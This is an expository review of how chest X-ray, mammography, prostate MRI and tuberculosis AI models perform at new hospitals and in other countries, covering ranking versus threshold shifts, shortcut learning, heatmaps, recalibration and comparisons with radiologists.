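Suppose two more hospitals try the model from the earlier example, each on 100 patients of whom 20 have an effusion. At Hospital B, the scanner lowers all the scores. Patients who would have scored 0.7 score 0.5, and patients who would have scored 0.5 score 0.3, but their order stays the same. At Hospital C, the model is worse at ranking patients with an effusion above patients without one.

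| | AUC | At a threshold of 0.5 | At a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.92 | 16 caught, 8 false alarms | 18 caught, 20 false alarms |
| Hospital B | 0.92 | 12 caught, 2 false alarms | 16 caught, 8 false alarms |
| Hospital C | 0.73 | 12 caught, 20 false alarms | 16 caught, 40 false alarms |

With the threshold left at 0.5, sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 at both hospitals. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the original performance at Hospital B. At Hospital C, it restores the sensitivity but produces 40 false alarms instead of 8. If the threshold at Hospital C were raised until there were only 8 false alarms, the model would catch only 8 effusions.

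Recalibration means adjusting a model's scores or threshold to fit the new hospital. If the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the ROC curve doesn't change, but the model can operate at a better point on it. Worse ranking, misplaced thresholds and different prevalence can all change MCC, so any of them could explain why the CheXpert models' MCC for cardiomegaly dropped at the NIH.

### Learned shortcuts

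One reason ranking gets worse is that a model may have learned shortcuts. A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran the best-known study of how a model performs at new hospitals. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on chest X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each version on new patients from the same two sources and on 3,807 images from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table shows the AUC for pneumonia.

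| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. It was no better at detecting pneumonia within either hospital than a model trained there. It scored higher on the combined set because it could tell which hospital an image came from. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues showed that predicting pneumonia from each hospital's pneumonia rate alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

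A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

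Shortcuts can also exist within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model trained only on Mount Sinai images could have used the type of machine as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

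Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in prevalence caused the problem by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
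| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the combined test and the worse it did in Indiana. When prevalence was equal, the two results were almost the same. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The confidence interval for the 0.641 result, for example, runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

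The natural data contained all three kinds of change at once. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Zech and colleagues' software counted a Mount Sinai report as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate reflects a looser definition.

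Testing a model on X-rays from other hospitals does not expose every shortcut it has learned. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that detected the tube might do well at any hospital, yet miss the untreated patients for whom an alert would be most useful.

Newer networks also seem to retain information about an image's source, though the evidence is weaker. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, froze image encoders, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. They then trained a simple classifier that could predict from those numbers which folder of a public collection an image came from. The folders are not verified hospitals, so the encoders retain something about how the data was organised but may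 not recognise a hospital as Zech and colleagues' network did.

### How often accuracy falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms for reading medical images of all kinds. Performance fell at a new institution for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No characteristic of the studies predicted the size of the fall.

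The studies used different measures, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the models ranked cases less accurately or used thresholds that were wrong for the new data. The external datasets were also usually smaller than the internal ones, so individual results are noisy, and teams may not have published their worst results. Yu and colleagues advise caution about algorithms that improved on external data, because test data may have leaked into training or the new cases may have been unrepresentative.

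A model's AUC can fall on a new dataset partly because that dataset is harder, or more noisily labelled, even for a model trained on it. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, trained the same type of network separately on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and tested each version on all four. The version trained on ChestX-ray14 had a mean AUC of 0.834 on its own test set and 0.682 on CheXpert, a fall of 0.152. The version trained on CheXpert scored only 0.804 on CheXpert, so about 0.03 of the fall came from CheXpert being harder or more noisily labelled. The remaining 0.12 came from training on a different dataset. The CheXpert version scored slightly higher on PadChest, a Spanish dataset (0.816), than on CheXpert.

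A model's accuracy can depend more on patients' age than on their country. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, all trained only on adults, on data from five countries. The best model, MAVL, had an AUC of 0.95 for pneumonia in adults from Nanjing, China, but 0.81 in children from the same city. The average across all eight models was 0.81 for the adults and 0.57 for the children. Both averages are probably too low, because one model did much worse than chance across the Chinese tests, which suggests a technical fault.

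### Keeping the old threshold

The clearest evidence that ranking and thresholds can perform differently comes from *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026). They trained two networks of different designs on ChestX-ray14 and chose a threshold for each finding using other NIH images. They then tested both networks with those thresholds on 720 CheXpert images and the 3,000 VinDr-CXR test images.

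The first network still ranked images well at Stanford and in Hanoi. Its mean AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the eight findings the two collections share. On the ten findings shared by the NIH and Hanoi collections, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues suggest this is because the Hanoi radiologists' labels are cleaner than the NIH's, which were derived from reports. The mix of patients probably also raised the AUC, as more than two thirds of the Hanoi images have no finding.

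The thresholds did much worse. At Stanford, the first network's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it caught one of 121 cases. The second network caught none. The first network's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136, yet its AUC was above 0.82 for both findings. If its scores for patients with and without edema formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between their peaks would have given a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.75.

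Edema was much more common in the Stanford images (17%) than in the NIH images (2%), but this doesn't explain the large drop in sensitivity, because prevalence does not affect sensitivity at a fixed threshold. The model must have given lower scores to patients with edema at Stanford, because the images, the patients or the definition of edema differed. Most of the Stanford X-rays with a recorded view were anteroposterior, compared with 38% at the NIH.

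A model's thresholds can be too high or too low at a new site. The second network's sensitivity rose from 0.495 to 0.700 for atelectasis at Stanford and from 0.202 to 0.447 for fibrosis in Hanoi. A hospital therefore can't correct for the move by lowering every threshold.

LuAna, a tool that Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues developed with Brazil's health ministry, shows a similar pattern. Their paper, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026), describes a trial of LuAna in nine cities and compares its results on their own validation data with its results on 1,092 other X-rays.

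| Finding | AUC, internal → external | Sensitivity, internal → external | Specificity, internal → external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.87 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.92 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.90 |
| Consolidation | 0.78 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.70 |

The AUC was higher in the second test for all four findings, but the share of atelectasis cases the tool missed rose from about one in eight to almost half. The protocol lists one set of thresholds, so the tool probably used the same ones in both tests. If so, its scores for atelectasis must have been lower in the second. A doctor who relied on the improved AUC would not have expected so many misses.

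### A commercial system in Turkey and Bulgaria

Hospitals that buy a finished product usually have to start with the manufacturer's threshold. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a Turkish product with European certification, at its default threshold of 0.50. The manufacturer had trained it on more than 300,000 X-rays from fixed and mobile machines. The test used X-rays from 940 adults at hospitals in Istanbul, Izmir, Ankara and Sofia, and none of their images had been used to develop the product.

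Every patient also had a CT scan, which shows far more than an X-ray. The scan had to be within two days of the X-ray for findings that change quickly, such as effusion, and within 14 days for the others. At each hospital, a chest radiologist and at least one resident used the CT to decide which findings were present, then counted only those that could reasonably be seen on the X-ray. The system also had to mark a finding in the right place to get credit.

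| Finding | Patients with it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 197 | 84% | 87% | 63% |
| Consolidation or opacity | 172 | 77% | 82% | 49% |
| Atelectasis | 143 | 64% | 91% | 56% |
| Nodule or mass | 91 | 77% | 89% | 43% |
| Edema | 42 | 74% | 95% | 43% |
| Fracture | 32 | 91% | 98% | 58% |
| Pneumothorax | 21 | 90% | 98% | 48% |

For pleural effusion, sensitivity ranged from 69% to 91% across hospitals, specificity from 81% to 95%, and positive predictive value from 14% to 89%. Most of the variation in predictive value comes from prevalence, which was 4.3% at the Istanbul hospital and 32.9% in Sofia. If sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals equaled the overall values, the predictive value would still be 22% in Istanbul and 76% in Sofia.

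The differences in sensitivity and specificity need another explanation, such as different patients, machines or reference readers. Some may be due to chance, since Istanbul had only 13 patients with an effusion. The paper's significance tests do not establish whether they are. The tests give p < 0.001 for differences in pneumothorax sensitivity between hospitals, but the system missed only two of 21 cases in total, too few to produce that p-value.

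The system gave only yes-or-no answers, so Basar and colleagues could not draw an ROC curve. They could not tell whether a hospital with low sensitivity needed only a different threshold or whether the system ranked its patients badly. They also had no radiologists read the same X-rays for comparison, although radiologists' accuracy can change from one hospital to another.

### Choosing the threshold after the test

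Other studies avoid a misplaced threshold by choosing a new one from the test results. Their results show what the model could achieve with a well-placed threshold, rather than what a hospital would get by using the model without adjusting the threshold.

Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, tested the second-placed entry in a 2020 RSNA competition on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The model reads CT scans, not X-rays. On 1,038 patients from the university hospital in Dresden, Germany, it had an AUC of 0.94, compared with the 0.89 its developer had reported. The researchers picked a threshold of 0.50 because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on these same patients. At that threshold, sensitivity was 0.80 and specificity was 0.97.

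Patient selection may explain some of the improvement. Hahlbohm and colleagues excluded scans whose reports were unclear about whether there was a clot, which probably removed difficult cases. But errors in the reference standard lowered the model's measured accuracy. When the researchers rechecked the 17 apparent false alarms, they found that five of the patients did have a clot.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on clot size. It missed none of the 136 clots in the main arteries, 55 of the 303 in the medium-sized branches, and 45 of the 72 that were only in the smallest branches. If the share of the smallest clots had been twice as high, the same model at the same threshold would have had a sensitivity of about 0.73 instead of 0.80. Sensitivity can therefore differ between hospitals with different case mixes, even if they use identical scanners and definitions.

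Hahlbohm and colleagues also simulated lower prevalences by randomly removing patients with clots. The AUC hardly moved, as expected.

Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, tested their product on 1,045 images from a São Paulo teaching hospital. The product sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.927, which is evidence that its ranking carried over to this hospital. The reported sensitivity of 0.845 and specificity of 0.861 are likely to be slightly too high for new patients there, because the thresholds were set from the ROC curves of the same images.

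### Can heatmaps show when a model is wrong?

A hospital that has just installed a model usually has no reference standard for its new patients. Many products display a heatmap, or saliency map, showing which parts of the image contributed most to the score, so that a doctor can notice when the score was based on the wrong part.

Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 520 findings at Stanford. The hottest point of the first network's heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, marked a point inside it 88.8% of the time.

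The researchers then tested whether how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest could separate correct flags from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first network's heatmaps scored 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. Confidence, measured simply as the distance between the model's score and the threshold, scored between 0.61 and 0.69 across both networks and all three sites. Combining the heatmaps with confidence, using a formula fitted at the NIH, improved error detection by at most 0.011 and made it worse for the first network in Hanoi.

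Heatmaps fail at this partly because of how they are made. In the first network, the values in the map add up to the score, apart from a constant, so a false alarm with a high score also has high values somewhere in the map, usually in the chest, as a correct answer does. A map that highlights the lungs does not rule out a shortcut either, since Zech and colleagues found that most parts of an image contain clues to which hospital it came from.

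Confidence was a better guide to which flags were false alarms than heatmap position, though still a weak one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the first network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps were most centred on the chest reduced it to 50.3%.

### Pooled training, fine-tuning and local thresholds

Resetting the threshold with local data is the easiest remedy, and the Stanford edema result suggests that it can recover a lot of the lost accuracy. It requires reliably labelled X-rays from the new hospital. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.80 to within 0.10, a hospital needs about 60 patients with the finding. For pleural effusion, that means labelling about 150 randomly chosen X-rays at CheXpert's prevalence (40%) or about 1,650 at VinDr-CXR's (3.7%). A hospital can label fewer X-rays by including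 a higher proportion of patients with the finding, but it then has to use its true prevalence to calculate the positive predictive value. It should also check the new threshold on different patients from those used to choose it.

Local thresholds can't help where the ranking is poor, as at Hospital C. Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on local images, could help. Pooch and colleagues recommend collecting a small dataset from the machines on which the model will run, but did not test this. In their results, a network trained on CheXpert scored 0.12 higher on CheXpert than one trained on ChestX-ray14, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Some of that gain may come from learning how Stanford's reports are worded and how the labelling software processes them, which would not help patients. Fine-tuning can also teach a model local shortcuts, such as relying on the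 difference between Mount Sinai's two types of portable machine. Because fine-tuning produces a new model, earlier test results no longer apply. Bueno da Silva and colleagues have locked both the model and its thresholds for their trial, so the results will show how one fixed version performs across nine cities.

Developers can train a model on pooled images from many hospitals before it reaches a new site, without needing local labels. In Zech and colleagues' study, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained on one source. With only 39 pneumonia cases, this is weak evidence that pooling helped. The study is often cited against pooling because the pooled model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but differences in prevalence inflated the 0.931. Developers can make a model less likely to learn shortcuts by selecting training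 images so that each finding is equally common at every hospital, as in Zech and colleagues' balanced set. Even a varied training set does not guarantee stable results, as the differences between the Turkish and Bulgarian hospitals show.

Researchers have also tried to remove the shortcuts directly. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model that was trained to ignore whether an X-ray was anteroposterior or posteroanterior and did better at outside hospitals than a standard model. Bouaziz and colleagues had less success. The method that removed the most information about an image's source also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most. They also used a technique that makes images from two hospitals look alike to the network, and as they applied it more strongly, the AUC at the new hospital rose and then fell. Some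 differences between hospitals' images reflect how ill the patients are, so removing them can also remove signs of disease.

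## Does a result against radiologists carry over to another country?

When researchers test a model at a new hospital, they usually change the cases, the radiologists it is compared with, and the panel that decides which answers are right. The model can therefore stay ahead with lower accuracy if the radiologists' scores also fall, or lose its lead with the same accuracy if the new radiologists are better.

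### Eight Stanford-trained models at the NIH

In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar and colleagues ran eight CheXpert-trained models on 420 NIH images. The models' average MCC was 0.578 and the radiologists' was 0.537. At Stanford, the averages had been nearly equal, at 0.570 for the models and 0.568 for the radiologists. On average, five of the eight models did significantly better than the radiologists at the NIH, and none did significantly worse. Across the eight models and five findings, the models did significantly better than the radiologists in 16 of 40 comparisons at the NIH and six of 40 at Stanford.

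The table shows the models' lead in MCC, with 95% intervals. A negative number means that the radiologists were ahead.

| Finding | Lead at Stanford | Lead at the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | −0.050 (−0.092 to −0.007) | 0.032 (−0.019 to 0.078) |
| Edema | 0.043 (−0.033 to 0.114) | 0.044 (−0.028 to 0.124) |
| Atelectasis | 0.039 (−0.029 to 0.106) | 0.060 (−0.003 to 0.126) |
| Consolidation | −0.022 (−0.104 to 0.076) | 0.096 (0.027 to 0.155) |
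| Cardiomegaly | 0.077 (0.040 to 0.135) | 0.025 (−0.028 to 0.078) |
| Published average | 0.002 (−0.028 to 0.030) | 0.041 (0.010 to 0.072) |

Rajpurkar and colleagues argue that a model's lead over radiologists is a better guide than its raw score to how well it performs on new data. In their example, cardiomegaly, the models' MCC fell by 0.126 at the NIH, but the radiologists' also fell, by 0.074. Subtracting the radiologists' score from the model's should cancel out any difference in how hard the images are.

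This works only if difficulty alone affects the radiologists' score. But both the benchmark radiologists and the reference panel were different at the NIH. The new readers may have been worse at judging heart size or more reluctant to call a heart enlarged. Images that are hard for radiologists are also not always equally hard for a neural network.

Enriching the NIH set causes a further problem, because a change in prevalence affects some readers' MCC more than others'. In the earlier example of two equally skilled radiologists, the strict one leads the lenient one by 0.16 in MCC when 20% of patients have the finding, but they tie at 50%. A lead can therefore grow or shrink between two datasets even though neither reader has changed.

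The average lead grew by 0.039, which could also be due to chance. Combining the two published intervals gives a range for that growth from just below zero to about 0.08. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals don't seem to account for which radiologists were chosen.

### The same images at the radiologists' threshold

An earlier experiment shows how much the NIH result depends on the models' thresholds. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran ten leading entries from the CheXpert competition on the same 420 images. For each finding, they set the models' thresholds to match the radiologists' average specificity, then compared sensitivity.

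| Finding | Radiologists' specificity | Radiologists' sensitivity | Models' sensitivity | Models' MCC lead in *CheXternal* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.924 | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.025 |
| Atelectasis | 0.806 | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.060 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.032 |
| Edema | 0.925 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.044 |
| Consolidation | 0.935 | 0.456 | 0.443 | 0.096 |

The two measures rank the findings in nearly opposite order. Cardiomegaly is the models' best finding at matched specificity and their weakest by MCC, while consolidation is their weakest at matched specificity and their best by MCC. The two groups of models probably overlapped but were not identical, and both came from the top of the same competition.

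For cardiomegaly, a sensitivity of 0.617 and a specificity of 0.924 give an MCC of 0.56 to 0.58 at any prevalence from 20% to 50%. *CheXternal* reports an MCC of 0.517 for the models. Badly placed thresholds, which the previous section showed are common at new hospitals, could therefore account for up to half of the drop that Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute to harder images.

For consolidation, the models clearly beat the radiologists on MCC but had no lead at the radiologists' false alarm rate. The MCC lead must therefore come from thresholds that let the models flag more patients than the radiologists did. In *CheXpedition*, about 80% of one model's consolidation errors on the NIH X-rays were missed cases, most of them small or faint.

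### Phone photographs

*CheXternal* also contains a cleaner experiment, which used the same patients, reference standard and radiologists' reads as before. A physician displayed the X-rays of CheXpert's 500 test patients on an ordinary monitor and photographed them with a phone, spending at most five seconds on each. Clinics without a digital link to a specialist sometimes send X-rays this way. The radiologists had read the original images.

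All eight models did significantly worse on the photographs, and their average MCC fell from 0.570 to 0.534. Three fell significantly below the radiologists, and the other five remained level with them. The drop in MCC was largest for cardiomegaly (0.063) and pleural effusion (0.049). Only the images changed, so the photographs must have caused the drop. Differences on the NIH images can't be traced to a single cause, because the patients, readers and panel all changed together.

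Neither experiment tests a move to another country, since Stanford and the NIH are both American.

### Mammograms from Britain and the United States

The best-known comparison of a model with radiologists in two countries is *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020), which tested a Google model on mammograms from 25,856 British women and 3,097 American women. It compared the model with the decisions radiologists had made at the time of screening. In Britain, where two radiologists read each mammogram, it used the first reader's decision. The reference standard was whether the woman was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months in Britain or 27 months in the United States, rather than a panel's opinion of the image.

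| | Britain: first reader | Britain: model | United States: radiologist | United States: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.7% | 65.4% | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 94.1% | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The model's sensitivity was 7.9 percentage points lower in the United States than in Britain, but the radiologists' was 14.6 points lower, so the model's lead was much larger in the United States. Reporting only the leads would suggest that the model worked better on American women.

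These figures do not prove that American radiologists are less skilled. British women have a screening mammogram every three years and American women usually every one or two, so the cancers in the American set had less time to grow and may have been harder to see. The American images also came from a single academic centre.

McKinney and colleagues then retrained the model on British data alone and tested it on the American women. It still beat the American radiologists, by 8.1 points in sensitivity and 3.5 in specificity, compared with 9.4 and 5.7 for the version trained on both countries. The *CheXpedition* paper correctly cites this as evidence that a model can carry over to another country. It is weaker evidence that the lead over radiologists carries over too, because the American radiologists' low scores left more room for a lead. The study also did not test a model trained only on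 American data against British radiologists.

### Prostate MRI in many countries

The study with the widest geographical spread is about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the prostate. Radiologists score suspicious areas from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and men with a score of 3 or more usually have a biopsy. The aim is to find "clinically significant" cancers, which are those that a pathologist places in Gleason grade group 2 or higher.

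*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Fütterer and colleagues, 2024) first compared an AI system with 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries on 400 scans from the Netherlands and Norway. The AI did better than the average of these readers. But it did not do better on 1,000 scans when compared with the readings that hospitals had made in routine practice, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the radiologists, and the study could not confirm that the AI was no worse.

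The 62 invited radiologists had an average sensitivity of 89.4% and specificity of 57.7%, far below the routine readings. The hospital radiologists who made the routine readings could consult colleagues and knew the patient's history. Their readings also largely decided who had a biopsy, so some of the cancers they missed were never found, which inflates their sensitivity.

The second round, SCARLET-1, appeared in *Radiology* in October 2026. Its protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), describes a new model, PI-CAI-2B, trained on 18,371 scans from 26 cities in 14 countries. One contributor, Hospital 108 in Hanoi, also supplied X-rays for VinDr-CXR. The team tested the model on patients from three clinical trials. PRIME covered men with suspected cancer in 18 cities in 11 countries,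 while STHLM3-MRI in Stockholm and IP1-PROSTAGRAM in and near London tested screening.

The main measure was how often the model agreed with the "standard of care" diagnosis, which came from the biopsy if there was one and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists. The team chose this measure because many men with a clear MRI never had a biopsy (33% in PRIME, 59% in London and 67% in Stockholm), so nobody could check whether the MRI had missed a cancer.

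The benchmark was an "average radiologist" whom none of the three trials employed. The team calculated how often the 62 readers from the first round had agreed with the diagnosis on the 400 Dutch and Norwegian scans. At a PI-RADS cutoff of 3, they agreed on 89.5% of the men with significant cancer and 58.1% of the others. The team then weighted these figures by each trial's prevalence. For PRIME, where 30% of the men had significant cancer:

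expected agreement = 0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%

For the two screening trials, the team used a cutoff of 4. The model passed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above the radiologists' figure minus 5 points. The AUCs and agreement figures in the table come from *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) and *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026). The radiologists' figure for Stockholm is the protocol's estimate. The last column shows the agreement a program would reach by declaring every man free of significant cancer.

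| Trial | Patients | Prevalence | Model's AUC | Model's agreement | Average radiologist | Clearing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | 30% | 0.86 | 83.0% | 67.4% | 70% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | 17% | 0.89 | 87.9% | 74.6% | 83% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | 4% | 0.84 | 87.7% | 72.8% | 96% |

The model passed in all three trials, as would a program that cleared every patient. The AUCs show that the model is far more useful than such a program, but they don't compare it with radiologists.

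Most of the 15.6-point lead in PRIME probably comes from the choice of threshold. The radiologists had to use a PI-RADS cutoff of 3, which favours catching cancers over avoiding false alarms, while the model used the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the protocol's simulation, at a prevalence of 30%, a model with an AUC of 0.85 reaches 77.2% agreement at that threshold. When its specificity matches the radiologists', agreement falls to 67.0%, almost exactly the average radiologist's figure. Saha and colleagues concluded that the model performed comparably to standard readings, which fits the evidence better than the 15-point leads do.

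Using one imported benchmark prevents differences between local radiologists from distorting comparisons between trials, but it also means that the main result does not show whether the model would beat the radiologists in Stockholm or London. Hall reports secondary results that compare the model with the readings made during the trials. At a threshold with high specificity, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the Stockholm radiologists, but it more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London it found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. The model therefore called cancer more readily than the radiologists in Stockholm and less readily than those in London.

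Yesil reports that the AUC also varied by site. It was below 0.80 at 7 of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 8. Much of this spread could be chance. PRIME averaged 26 patients per city, about eight of whom had significant cancer. With so few patients, a model with a true AUC of 0.86 everywhere would score below 0.80 at about a quarter of sites and above 0.90 at about a third. Image quality had a clearer effect, with an AUC of 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on poor ones. Age, ethnicity and other patient characteristics shifted the mean AUC by only 0.02. AI may therefore perform worse in a country with older scanners, even if the patients are no different.

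### Tuberculosis software and local radiologists

Tuberculosis datasets include chest X-rays from countries that rarely appear in the large public collections. American collections such as CheXpert have no tuberculosis label, so *CheXpedition* used the models' consolidation scores to detect it. The ten models, which had never trained on tuberculosis, had an average AUC of 0.851 on 662 X-rays from Shenzhen in China and 138 from Montgomery County in the United States. A model's average AUC over all five CheXpert findings predicted its tuberculosis result well (R² = 0.78), but its AUC for consolidation did not (R² = 0.011). No radiologists read these X-rays for comparison.

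*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared five commercial software products with a group of three Bangladeshi radiologists. The radiologists read and the software scored X-rays from 23,954 people aged 15 or over who came to three screening centres in Dhaka. The reference standard was Xpert, a laboratory test that detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in sputum.

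All five products outperformed the radiologists. Their AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, but only two met the World Health Organization's minimum target for a triage test, a specificity of 70% at a sensitivity of 90%. All five did worse in older people and in people with past tuberculosis, probably because old scars can look like active disease.

In an earlier study, *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, Qin, Sander and colleagues (2019) compared three products with two groups of radiologists on 1,196 outpatients in Nepal and Cameroon, using Xpert as the reference standard. When they set each product's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, the products had significantly higher specificity, with one exception. A single threshold for both countries gave different results at each site.

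Using a laboratory test as the correct answer makes results from different countries easier to compare, because local habits of reading X-rays cannot affect it. Xpert misses some cases, so a reader who correctly spots tuberculosis in one of those patients is marked wrong. These results apply to one disease that is common in the people tested, and to software designed to detect it. They are weak evidence of how the same products would compare with radiologists in a hospital where most shadows on the lung have other causes, as the Danish study of commercial tools found.

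### Do radiologists in different countries read alike?

Radiologists in two countries, like individual radiologists, can differ in skill or only in their thresholds, meaning how willing they are to report a finding.

When the 62 prostate readers became less willing to call a case positive, moving their cutoff from 3 to 4, their sensitivity fell from 89.5% to 84.6% and their specificity rose from 58.1% to 72.4%. If the curve is binormal, the two pairs correspond to AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87, which is nearly the same skill. Similarly skilled radiologists in two countries could therefore have specificities 14 points apart because their cutoffs differ by one step. A model at a fixed threshold could then seem to produce fewer false alarms than one country's radiologists and more than the other's.

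The clearest measured difference between radiologists in different countries is how often they recall women after breast screening. *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2003) analysed mammograms from the late 1990s. Among women aged 50 to 54 having their first screening mammogram, radiologists in a large American registry recalled 14.4% for further tests, compared with 7.6% in the British programme. Screening found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the United States and 6.3 in Britain.

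Greater willingness to recall women does not alone explain this difference. If American radiologists had been just as skilled and only more willing to recall women, they should have found more cancers. They recalled 68 more women per 1,000 but found no more cancers. British screening radiologists have to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while American rules require 960 over two years, so practice may have contributed. The use of a second reader in Britain and the risk of being sued in the United States may also have contributed. The women may have differed too. Some of the American "first" mammograms may have followed earlier ones that the registry had missed, which would leave fewer cancers to find.

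There is much less evidence for chest X-rays. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Chest Radiograph* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), from the group that built VinDr-CXR, measured agreement among six experienced Vietnamese radiologists before and after they saw a model's suggestions. Their mean Fleiss' kappa rose by 1.5% and their agreement with the model by 3.3%. No readers from another country took part, so the study cannot show whether Vietnamese radiologists read X-rays differently from American ones.

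*CheXthought* comes closer, because readers in 71 countries looked at X-rays from one American hospital. Sharma and colleagues split the readers' agreement by finding and by level of training, but they compared continents by the wording of the readers' descriptions. They pooled the descriptions from each continent and scored how similar the pools were. The scores ranged from 0.945 for North America and Asia to 0.609 for South America and Oceania. The pools probably covered different images and contained very different numbers of descriptions, so a low score need not mean that the radiologists saw different things. Two readers can also describe an X-ray differently and still agree on whether it shows an effusion.

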